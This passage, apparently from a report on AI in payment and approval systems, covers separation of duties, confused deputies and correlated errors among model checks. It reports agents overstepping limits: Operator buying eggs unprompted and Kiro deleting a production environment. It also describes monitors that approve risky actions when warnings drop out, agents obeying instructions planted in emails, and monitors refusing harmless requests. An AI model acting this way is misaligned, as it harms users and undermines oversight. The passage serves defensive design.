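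The period of travel the Home Office searched also changed, from 12 months in the pilot to five years in the rollout. HMRC did not notice this at first because the proportion of claimants with a match stayed about the same. The longer period made HMRC more likely to question claims for children born after their parents had supposedly emigrated.

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making and that staff made each suspension. That may be accurate, but the staff had little reason to refuse one. The remaining checks before a suspension were for circumstances such as deaths, claims that had already ended and government employees posted abroad. In the busiest week, staff opened 5,240 enquiries.

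The most useful fix was to ask claimants for proof before suspending their payments. When HMRC restarted in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility first, and it restored the PAYE check. It began with 50 cases a week. Almost half of the claimants in the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, so a travel match is still wrong about half the time, though the ineligible share may rise because those cases tend to take longer to close. An eligible family that is wrongly matched now has to do some paperwork, but no longer loses its payments for weeks or months.

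The data matching found real errors, and HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. The National Audit Office encouraged HMRC to keep trying such methods. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, but that total is a poor measure of what the suspensions cost families. A family with two children went without about £45 a week while its payments were suspended.

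### Why these cases matter for learned models

MiDAS applied written rules and HMRC matched records, so neither system used a learned model. Replacing either with a learned fraud score would not have prevented the failures, because they came from how the agencies acted on the results. Michigan treated silence as proof of intent, and HMRC stopped payments before checking employment records.

A better model, given weekly figures, might have detected that a claimant's wages all came from the first six weeks of a quarter. But no model could determine from a cancelled booking alone that the passenger had stayed at home.

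Written rules are also easier to inspect than learned models. Anyone who read the MiDAS formula could see that it spread wages over weeks when people had not worked. A similar flaw in a learned model may show up only in tests or complaints.

### When a customer's agent pays

In all of these cases the institution's own system made the mistake. A bank or shop may also receive a payment request from a customer's agent. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees, without asking him. OpenAI had designed Operator to get the user's confirmation before a purchase, but that safeguard depended on the agent stopping to ask.

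In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel imagines a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt but not buy it. If the agent buys it anyway, the shop sees a valid access token, which shows that the customer once let the agent use the account. Only the company that runs the agent has the instruction not to buy, so the shop cannot know about it. Each company's records can be accurate without showing whether the customer authorized the purchase.

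Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to send that evidence along with the payment. It uses *mandates*, digitally signed records of what the user asked for and approved. In Google's original design, a user who is present at checkout signs a mandate for a specific basket and price. A user who wants the agent to buy something later signs one in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline.

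A digital signature lets the merchant and the payment company check who signed the mandate and whether anyone has altered it since. They can then use ordinary code to compare the purchase with the signed conditions. If the mandate is for $30 and the basket costs $31, the code can reject the purchase, however confident the agent is. This makes the mandate much stronger evidence than an old access token.

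A valid signature cannot prove that the agent understood the request, that it chose well, or that no merchant had paid to influence its choice. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the example of a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The signatures are all valid because the total is within the budget and every company delivers what the agent ordered.

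More detailed mandates would help with some of this. The family could sign for exact dates and add Wagman's suggested condition, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Code can check those conditions if merchants describe their products in a standard form, but it can't check whether a hotel is pleasant. A user who has to list every preference may also find it quicker to book the holiday themselves.

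The simplest protection is to ask the user each time. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, requires a person to approve every purchase. Wagman expects this requirement to disappear, because an agent that always needs approval is little more than "a faster checkout button". She may be right about small purchases. For a nonrefundable $2,000 flight, one more tap takes almost no effort, and the approval screen can show the dates for the customer to check.

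### Who bears the loss

*AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (PYMNTS, 2026) points out that an agent cannot be held legally responsible under existing US law, so a person or a company bears the loss from its mistakes. According to Wagman, no rule yet determines which of them bears it when an agent stays within its spending limit but departs from what the user wanted.

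Older rules still apply, and they fit badly. US law limits a customer's loss from an *unauthorized* debit, but a payment generally does not count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it access to the account and has not told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The rule is meant for cases like a relative using the customer's card and PIN, and it is unclear how it applies to software. Credit card customers can also dispute goods that did not arrive as agreed, but the holiday flights were exactly what the agent agreed to buy.

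By late 2026 several answers were competing:

- **The customer pays.** Some banks' terms point this way. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported on 8 December that California was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting such losses to customers who let agents into their accounts.
- **The AI company pays.** A New York enforcement attorney argued for this when software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).
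- **Whoever could have prevented the loss most cheaply pays.** Wagman suggests this as one test. She compares it with the card industry's decision to make whichever party had not adopted chip technology bear certain counterfeit losses.

The third approach creates the best incentives, and signed mandates would make it easier to apply. If the purchase broke a signed condition, the merchant or payment company could easily have refused it. If it met every condition but ignored the user's request, the AI company was better placed to prevent the error. A user who signed a vague mandate after a clear warning has a weaker claim. Banks can fairly object to paying in that last case, since they saw only a valid instruction.

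Congress had not settled the matter. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records. It would also direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require evidence linking the user's instruction to the shop's and payment company's records.

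### A payment design from request to settlement

The following design lets a model approve most invoices on its own at a company that pays about 400 a week. The amounts are examples, and the company should replace them with figures based on its own error costs.

| Step | What the model may do | What lets the payment continue |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Read the invoice and extract the supplier, order number, amount and account | Code confirms that the supplier exists and that nobody has paid this invoice before |
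| Bank account | Point out a difference from the account on file | Code uses the account on file. A change needs a call-back and a three-day hold |
| Match | Find the likely order and explain any discrepancy | Code compares the order, delivery record and invoice |
| Approval | Approve matched invoices up to $4,000, and recommend a decision on the rest | The finance director's signed policy covers the small ones. A manager approves larger ones, and a second manager joins above $50,000 |
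| Release | Nothing | A separate program checks the approval and stops model-approved payments at $50,000 a day |
| Settlement | Nothing | The bank sends the money to the account in the approved record |
| Reconciliation | Match bank entries to invoices and suggest explanations for the rest | An employee who approved none of the payments reviews exceptions and a random sample every week |

A fraudster who has broken into a supplier's mailbox might send a $3,800 invoice for a real delivery, with a new bank account. The model correctly matches the invoice to the order and the amount, and $3,800 is low enough for it to approve. But the payment can go only to the account on file, and the model has no permission to edit the supplier's record, even if it accepts the email as genuine. When an employee calls the number on file, the supplier denies asking for a change.

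If the model misread an amount, the amount wouldn't match the order, so code would send the invoice to a manager. If the model and this check both failed in a way nobody foresaw, the daily limit would cap the loss at $250,000 over the five working days before the weekly review.

Refunds need fewer steps because code can restrict them to the card that paid for the purchase and limit the amount to the price minus earlier refunds. Within those limits and a daily cap, a model can judge whether a complaint about a broken lamp is believable. A customer who lies convincingly may keep the lamp and get the money back, but can't have the money sent to another account.

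For benefits, the model may select claims for review, but it should not stop a payment. The agency first checks another source, such as current employment records, and then writes to the claimant while payments continue. If the claimant doesn't answer, staff try another way to reach them before an official decides whether to suspend payments. To allege fraud, an official needs evidence that the claimant meant to deceive, which neither a mismatch in the records nor an unanswered letter provides.

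## Separating the right to propose, approve and carry out

In the payment design above, the model can approve a small invoice but can't send the money or change a supplier's bank account. These limits are the main reason its mistakes stay small. The same arrangement suits account recovery, software changes and other acts where one wrong verdict could cause serious harm. Institutions have long used it with people and ordinary programs, but some of the usual ways of enforcing it stop working when one of the parties is a model.

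### From two keys to separate duties

A bank's safe-deposit box often needs two keys, one held by the customer and one by the bank. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) made this a design principle for computers and called it *separation of privilege*. When different people or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open the lock. The principle is useful for models because it covers honest mistakes as well as dishonesty. But it doesn't work if one party holds both keys, as when an agent has the passwords of both a clerk and a manager.

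David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, applied the idea to business records in 1987. They argued that military security is mostly about keeping secrets, while companies mostly need to prevent fraud and error. In the Clark–Wilson model, employees can change important records only through programs that somebody has certified to keep the records consistent. A clerk can post a payment, for example, but can't edit the ledger directly. The system keeps a list of which person may run which program on which records. The company uses this list to divide each transaction among several people, and whoever certifies a program may not run it.

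A language model is better treated as a user than as a certified program, because nobody can guarantee that it will keep the records consistent regardless of what text it reads. As a user, it can choose which certified program to run and supply the details, and the list can limit which programs it may run, as it does for a clerk.

Separation of duties is now a standard requirement for US government systems. It is control AC-5 in NIST's catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). An organization must identify and document the duties that need separating, then set system permissions to match. For example, staff who administer access shouldn't also administer the audit logs, because they could grant themselves access and erase the evidence.

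NIST warns that violations of separation of duties can span several systems. An employee who can create suppliers in one program and approve invoices in another can pay a company that doesn't exist, even though each program's permissions look harmless on their own. An agent connected to a dozen systems can easily end up with a similar combination of permissions.

### Separate roles or separate cases

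*Static separation* means one party never holds both roles. If Maria proposes refunds, she can't approve anyone's. *Dynamic separation* lets her do both, but never on the same case, so she can approve Tom's refunds and he can approve hers.

Static separation is easier to enforce because it needs only a fixed list of permissions, but it is harder on small teams. If an office's only approver is ill, refunds stop. Dynamic separation avoids this, but the software has to record who did what on each case. Nash and Poland (1990) described a dynamic policy that businesses used in practice and that the US government's standard security mechanisms of the time couldn't enforce by themselves. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. It separated duties sensibly but didn't follow all of Clark and Wilson's rules, so an institution can depart from the original model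 without losing the protection.

Two colleagues who always approve each other's cases may collude. NIST suggests rotating the people who give a second approval to make this harder.

For agents, static separation is usually the better choice, because creating another program account with fewer permissions costs much less than hiring another approver. Dynamic separation is also weaker when agents take part. The software typically checks only that the approver's name differs from the proposer's, so ten copies of the same agent with ten logins would pass. The check should treat all accounts that one model or one operator controls as a single party.

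### The confused deputy

Dividing permissions does not help if an outsider can borrow them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record statistics about its use. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

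Users could choose a file to receive extra output from the compiler. One user chose the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It used Tymshare's authority to write statistics and the user's authority to write the user's output, but it could not specify which authority it was using. Programming it to reject the billing file's name would not have protected the other sensitive files in the directory.

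His remedy was a *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as "an unforgeable ticket" proving that whoever presents it may use a particular object. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, and a user with no right to the billing file has no ticket for that file. Capabilities would have protected the billing file in this case, but they are not a complete defence, as Rajani, Garg and Rezk showed in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016).

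Meta's recovery tool was a deputy of this kind because it had permission to send a reset link for someone else's account, which the stranger asking for the link did not. Agents are especially exposed because they receive their employer's instructions and other people's documents as the same kind of text. An agent that reads supplier emails may treat a sentence in one of them as an order and carry it out with the company's permissions.

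Each request should carry the requester's own authority. When an agent helps a logged-in customer, it can work through that customer's session, which gives no access to other accounts. A customer who misleads the agent can then only get it to do things the customer could already do.

### Permissions and rules for agents

Many agents start with far more authority than they need because they run under an employee's login. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege* is that every program and user should have only the permissions needed for the job. NIST's version, control AC-6, explicitly covers programs that act on a user's behalf. An accounts clerk may need to delete a supplier's record twice a year, and her employer trusts her not to do it otherwise, but an agent that reads invoices for her never needs permission to delete records.

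Oracle's *The Problem with Trusting the Model* describes one way to narrow an agent's permissions. Before each action, a separate policy program checks the user's identity, the task they gave the agent and the company's rules. Each request covers one task, expires after a set time, and cannot change once the system has recorded it. If a clerk who can pay invoices asks the agent to find a missing one, the agent can search the invoices for the next few minutes but cannot pay any of them.

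Like the caps on refunds, these limits work only if ordinary software enforces them, because a model may misread an instruction or a customer may persuade it to ignore one.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, requires this separation in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*, a catalogue of requirements that an auditor can test. Beard discusses the standard's first full release in *OWASP AISVS 1.0*. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* (2026), a practitioner's review written before that release, says the standard's "non-negotiables" for agents include human approval for high-impact actions and access control "enforced by application logic, never by the model". The standard's chapter on agents, *Orchestration and Agentic Action*, adds limits on running time, spending and the number of tasks an agent can run at once.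 The software that runs the agent must enforce these limits itself, so a general spending cap elsewhere isn't enough.

A rule enforced outside the model can still depend on the model's output. Suppose a refund program checks a field called "manager approved", and the agent fills in that field. The agent then decides whether the refund is approved, even though the program enforces the rule perfectly. The auditor should therefore find out who can set each value that the rule uses.

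GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* (2026), sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, states the general principle: "models may propose; institutions determine; systems execute what has been determined". GOLDAi's founder sells software of this kind and has applied for a patent on it, so she has an interest in the conclusion. But her best example comes from the Board's own report. A bank's agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and the bank's analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The analysts can carefully examine a handful of rules, but they could not do the same for every transaction the rules affect.

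### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage in Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the Financial Times's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

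According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers involved could make changes without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

Amazon (2026) replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A *role*, a set of permissions that people or programs can use, had been set up wrongly, and Amazon said the same could have happened with any tool or with manual work. It added that the disruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything.

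The two accounts differ on whether the agent was to blame, but both describe the same missing separation. Amazon says the role allowed too much, while the Financial Times reports that an agent used an engineer's permissions without a second approval. Either way, one engineer's permissions were enough to interrupt the service without anyone else's agreement. Amazon is right that an engineer working by hand could have done the same damage with the same role, but that is also a reason to limit what any one role can do, whether a person or an agent is using it.

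Amazon also said that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts. This is useful, but it isn't separation of duties, because the request goes to the engineer who gave Kiro the task. That engineer can catch an unexpected step, but is less likely to question the task itself and may not know what else depends on the system they are changing.

Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use. The protection this gives depends on what the reviewer approves. A colleague who approves an afternoon's access hasn't considered whether the agent should delete anything, but one who has to approve the deletion itself will see it. Removing the delete permission from the agent's role would protect the system even when the reviewer is careless.

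Amazon also disputes a Financial Times report that another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, was involved in a second outage. The company called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The case for separate approval doesn't depend on who is right.

### Adding agents without adding checks

A company might add another agent as the missing second party. Whether this works depends on what the new agent can do alone. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a bank that wants to compensate a client. If a case handler can use the payment system directly, the handler can send the money alone. If the handler can only request a payment and a reviewer can only approve it, the bank needs both to send the money.

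Chen and colleagues describe a system by finding, for each outcome, the smallest groups of parties that can bring it about. In the first version of the bank, the smallest group that can pay the client is the handler alone. In the second, it is the handler and the reviewer together. Hiring a second handler with direct access to payments would create another group of one. Chen and colleagues call this *replication*, because the new party gets a copy of existing authority. Under *separation*, an act also requires the new party's participation.

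They applied this method to three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode) with a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of passwords.

| Setting | Outcomes the system can bring about | Outcomes one party can bring about alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking the user for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 |
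| OpenCode, building or planning | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI, default with a model as reviewer | 552 | 11 |

Giving Codex full access barely changes what the system can do, but 279 outcomes no longer need the user's approval. The name of a setting is poor evidence of what an agent can do. OpenCode's planning setting, for example, blocks the ordinary way of editing files, but the agent can still change them by other means, so it can bring about exactly the same outcomes as in the building setting.

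Adding agents often duplicates authority. In Codex, an agent can start helper agents that inherit its permissions and approval settings. In OpenCode's building setting, each of four types of helper can bring about all 537 outcomes on its own, including a type meant only to explore the code.

Separating these rights can reduce the risk of a harmful action. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance in a given month of trying to delete something important. If five agents can each do so alone, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9%. If a deletion requires two agents to make the same mistake independently, the chance is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. That chance would be much higher if both agents tended to fail on the same cases, as two copies of one model may well do.

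Chen and colleagues' count does not settle that question, because they count every reviewer as a separate party, even one that is careless or resembles the agent it reviews. The count can also be too high if they missed an easier route to the outcome. It is most useful for finding workflows with no separation at all. A designer can list every route to each sensitive act and write down the smallest group that can complete it. If one party can complete the act alone, adding agents elsewhere won't help.

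### When "unverified" drops out of the record

An approver with real power to refuse can still fail if it receives someone's claim presented as fact. In many agent systems, one model proposes an action, a second summarizes the discussion, a third shortens the summary for storage, and a fourth, the *monitor*, decides whether the action may go ahead. The monitor usually sees only the shortened summary.

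In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested what happens when this process keeps a claim of authorization but drops the warning that nobody has checked it. Hu wrote 40 requests that would be acceptable with proper authorization and risky without it, such as approving a $9,800 invoice that has no matching purchase order. Each request came with one of four notes. The first made no claim about authorization. The second reported that a planning agent asserted the act was authorized and marked this "unverified". The third said only that the act was authorized, and the fourth marked that same statement "verified". The table shows how often four of the eleven monitors approved.

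| Monitor | No claim | Marked "unverified" | Unmarked claim | Marked "verified" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24% | 5% | 60% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75% | 9% | 98% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 6% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The first three monitors approved the claim less often when it was marked "unverified". Without that warning, they approved it about as often as a claim marked "verified". For Qwen2.5-3B, even a claim marked "unverified" raised the approval rate from 4% to 99%.

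The warning can disappear without an attacker. The summarizing models Hu tested dropped it from about one summary in eight, and the models that shortened notes for storage lost its meaning in 36% to 90% of the notes. In a full chain of models, three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky requests, compared with 0% to 5% when they saw the original warning. People lose warnings in the same way. In the Kimberlee Williams case, a face search by an unknown person became a statement that somebody had "recognized" her.

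Hu tried a better summarizer that preserved the warning's wording 98% of the time, but two monitors still approved 43% to 48% of the risky requests. The summaries often stated the claim of authorization first and put the warning at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to that claim.

Telling the monitors to reject unverified claims solved the problem for two models, but made one model more vulnerable and caused another to refuse many legitimate requests. Hu then put the status in a labelled data field inside the text. One summarizer kept it at least 85% of the time, and another only 10%.

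Hu therefore recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the claim and letting the monitor read it directly. The system that performs a check would write the result to a database that the summarizing models cannot edit. For the invoice, ordinary code would check that database for a manager's approval and stop the payment if it found none, regardless of the summary. Hu did not build or test a complete version of this remedy.

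The percentages are a poor guide to how today's strongest models would behave. Nine of the eleven monitors were small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and the other two were far from the strongest available. Stronger models may follow warnings more often. But even a perfect monitor can't read a warning that an earlier step deleted. It could refuse every unmarked claim, but it would then also refuse people with genuine authorization. The cautious monitors in Hu's test already had this problem. Three of them rejected between 47% and 100% of 16 harmless requests when they were given the original warning.

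### Account recovery, role by role

A recovery service that keeps a model as its first point of contact could divide the work like this.

| Role | Who holds it | What they may do | What they may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | The support assistant, a model | Talk to the user and request one act on one account | Change contact details, approve a request or send a link |
| Verify | Ordinary code | Send a code to a contact already on file and record whether the user returns it | Use a contact supplied in the conversation |
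| Approve routine cases | Ordinary code that applies a signed policy | Approve a reset when the verification record exists | Accept the assistant's word that it exists |
| Approve exceptions | A trained employee who did not handle the conversation | Examine other evidence and approve a new address | Make the change |
| Carry out | A separate program | Perform the act named in a valid approval | Act on a request without one |
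| Set the rules | Two security managers acting together | Change the policy and everyone's permissions | Approve individual cases |

The last row follows Clark and Wilson. Anyone who could change the policy alone could approve any case by rewriting the rule for it.

Each approval permits one exact act, once. It has a unique number and names the account, the act, the destination, the evidence, the approver and the expiry time. The approver's system signs it digitally, so the assistant cannot alter it. It is a single-use version of what Saltzer and Schroeder call a ticket.

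Suppose Ana has forgotten her password and can still read her email. The process runs as follows:

1. The assistant requests a password reset for Ana's account. It refers to her address as "contact 1" and never supplies an address itself.
2. The verification code emails a number to contact 1. Ana types it in, and the code records a success.
3. The policy code finds this record and approves one reset link to contact 1, valid for ten minutes.
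4. The sending program checks the signature and the expiry time, and confirms that contact 1 has not changed since the approval.
5. It marks the approval as used and then sends the link. If it crashes between these two steps, Ana has to ask again, but nobody can get a second link from the same approval.

If a stranger persuades the assistant that Ana has a new address, the assistant still cannot send a link there. It can only restart the process, which sends Ana an email she did not ask for. An approval for Ana's account also cannot be used for anyone else's, and it expires by the next day.

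A vaguer approval would remove most of this protection. If an employee approved "helping Ana regain access", the assistant could use that approval to replace her email address, turn off her two-factor authentication, or both.

People who can no longer use any contact on file need the exception route. The assistant collects their evidence, such as old receipts or details of a device they have used before. The employee examines the original evidence instead of the assistant's summary. If the employee approves, the service notifies every contact on file and waits three days before it adds the new address, so a real owner who still reads messages at one of the old contacts can object. A stranger who fools the employee can still get into the account if the owner doesn't respond.

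The designer also has to check the assistant's other permissions. If another tool lets it edit users' profiles, it could add a stranger's address to the account and then request a reset to a contact that is now "on file". Saltzer and Schroeder called for *complete mediation*, in which the system checks every access to every object. Here, this means every way of changing an address needs the same approval.

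### What separation costs

Most of the cost comes from the exceptions. Suppose the service receives 100,000 requests a month, and 90,000 come from users who can receive a code at a contact on file. Those requests need no employee and take only a minute or two. The other 10,000 take an employee 12 minutes each, or 2,000 hours a month, which is about 14 full-time jobs. At $40 an hour, the work costs $80,000 a month.

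Suppose also that 200 of the 10,000 requests come from strangers, that employees stop 90% of these, and that they wrongly refuse 5% of genuine owners. Compared with an assistant that approved everyone, the service prevents 180 takeovers a month at a cost of about $440 each. It also locks out 490 owners and makes the other 9,310 wait three days. This is probably worthwhile for bank accounts. A service might reasonably accept more takeovers in exchange for fewer lockouts for free accounts that hold little of value.

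Requiring a second employee to approve every exception would rarely make sense. If that person stopped half of the remaining 20 strangers, the service would prevent another 10 takeovers at about $7,500 each. It would also refuse several hundred more owners if the second employee wrongly refused as many as the first. The service could keep the second approval for accounts that could do unusual harm if taken over, such as a government's. Persuading users to set up a backup contact would often be better. If half of those who now need the exception route had one, the service could cut the staff time and the lockouts roughly in half.

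NIST tells organizations to consider the risks of requiring two approvals when an immediate response is needed to protect the public or the environment. It also describes an *audited override*, which lets specified people bypass the usual controls under conditions defined in advance and leaves a record. An engineer restoring a hospital's systems at 3 a.m. might use an emergency account that alerts the security team and expires after an hour. The next morning, a colleague would review everything the engineer did. Agents should not have access to this account, because they could then approve their own actions by declaring an emergency.

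## Choosing a second check that fails for different reasons

Splitting an act between two parties protects an institution only if the second party refuses when the first is wrong. Two copies of one model can hold separate permissions and still accept the same forged receipt. A second check is therefore less useful the more often both parties make mistakes on the same cases, which are called *correlated errors*.

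### What a second check buys

Suppose two checks each miss 2% of bad cases, such as forged invoices. If their misses were independent, only 0.04% of bad cases (2% of 2%) would get past both.

The correlation *r* measures how far the misses coincide. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the two checks miss exactly the same cases. When each check misses a share *p* of bad cases:

r = (chance that both miss − p²) / p(1 − p)

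The top line is the excess of joint misses over what independence predicts. The bottom line is the largest that excess could be, which happens when every miss is a joint one. Rearranging gives:

chance that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With *p* = 2% and *r* = 0.3, both checks miss 0.63% of bad cases, about 16 times as many as independent checks would.

| Correlation *r* | Bad cases that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
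|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 0.63% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 49% |
| 0.8 | 1.61% | 20% |
| 1 | 2.00% | 0% |

The cost rule for a further check should use the catch rate in the last column. A vendor who tests the second check on its own will report 98% regardless of *r*.

Correlation also reduces the benefit of better models. At *r* = 0.3, halving both miss rates to 1% only halves the joint misses, to 0.31%, whereas with independent checks it would quarter them. Keeping the original miss rates and reducing *r* to 0.1 would cut joint misses slightly more.

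Two checks can be correlated without sharing any defect, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose both checks always catch the crudest nine in ten forgeries, and each independently misses a fifth of the rest. Each check then misses 2% of all forgeries, and both miss the same 0.4%, so the correlation between their misses (*r*) is about 0.18.

A highly correlated check can still be worth its price. In the earlier invoice example, wrong approvals cost the company $8 per invoice on average. A second model that caught only 20% of them would save $1.60 per invoice, probably far more than it costs to run. But it would be a mistake for the company to assume a 98% catch rate and raise its payment limits to match.

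### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers have argued about this problem in *N-version programming*, where several people or teams write the same program separately and the finished versions vote on each output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

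Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases and then ran on a million more. A version failed a case if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a well-tested reference program.

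The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight versions failed at once. The students had made some of the same mistakes, such as checking for only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. The shared failures involved versions from both universities, even though they were 3,000 miles apart.

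Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's program was small, that the student programmers had followed no rigorous development method, and that 200 cases made a weak acceptance test. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that none of the UCLA studies had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test for it, using 20 other programs, and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. Yet in 2005 Lyu, who had also been one of the critics, and his coauthors Cai and Vouk still called fault correlation "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

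The critics may be right that a stricter method would produce fewer shared faults, but they did not show it. Knight and Leveson also did not claim that voting was useless. By their figures, a single version failed about 700 times in a million on average, and three versions voting together failed about 40 times.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems produced 48 acceptable versions in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with a predicted 115. Many versions made the same mistake when deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. They used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in versions from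 different vendors and in different languages.

Voting reduced failures here too. The average fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed errors that only one version made, but not errors that two of the three shared.

### How often language models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike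 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, using a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. More accurate models may therefore reduce *p* while raising *r*.

Those percentages describe which wrong answer two models choose when both are wrong, so they are not values of *r*. A check that can only approve or refuse has only one possible wrong answer in each case, so a designer needs to know how often both models are wrong at once.

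*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this for models current in mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The average correlation between different models ranged from 0.25 on graduate-level science questions to 0.53 on competition mathematics. On one set of questions, repeated answers from a single model had a correlation of 0.80, while six different models of similar accuracy had 0.42. If these values held for two checks that each miss 2% of bad cases, asking the same model twice would leave 1.6% of bad cases undetected, and using two different models would leave 0.9%. That is still about 20 times the 0.04% that two independent checks would leave.

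Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, and individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With *k* = 9 judges and *r* = 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because the answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. The panel did only 0.2 percentage points better than its best member.

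Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models' errors in estimating unfamiliar quantities correlated at 0.91 between attempts by the same model and 0.59 between different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. These figures compare the sizes of errors, so they can't be used directly in the formula for joint misses.

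The fact that two models come from different companies is weak evidence that they fail for different reasons. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that vendors train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same base models, and evaluate their products with the same tests. Two models checking a piece of work also usually judge it against the same specification, so an error in the specification gets past both.

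Asking a model to check its own work is even worse. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each check took place in a fresh conversation that did not identify which model had written the answer. The models still accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. Hiding the author is therefore not enough, presumably because whatever made an answer look right to the model the first time does so again.

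Models used as graders also favour answers from similar models. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model grade answers from a smaller Qwen model and from a Llama model. It marked 71% of the Qwen answers and 67% of the Llama answers as correct, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

### When a second model is worth adding

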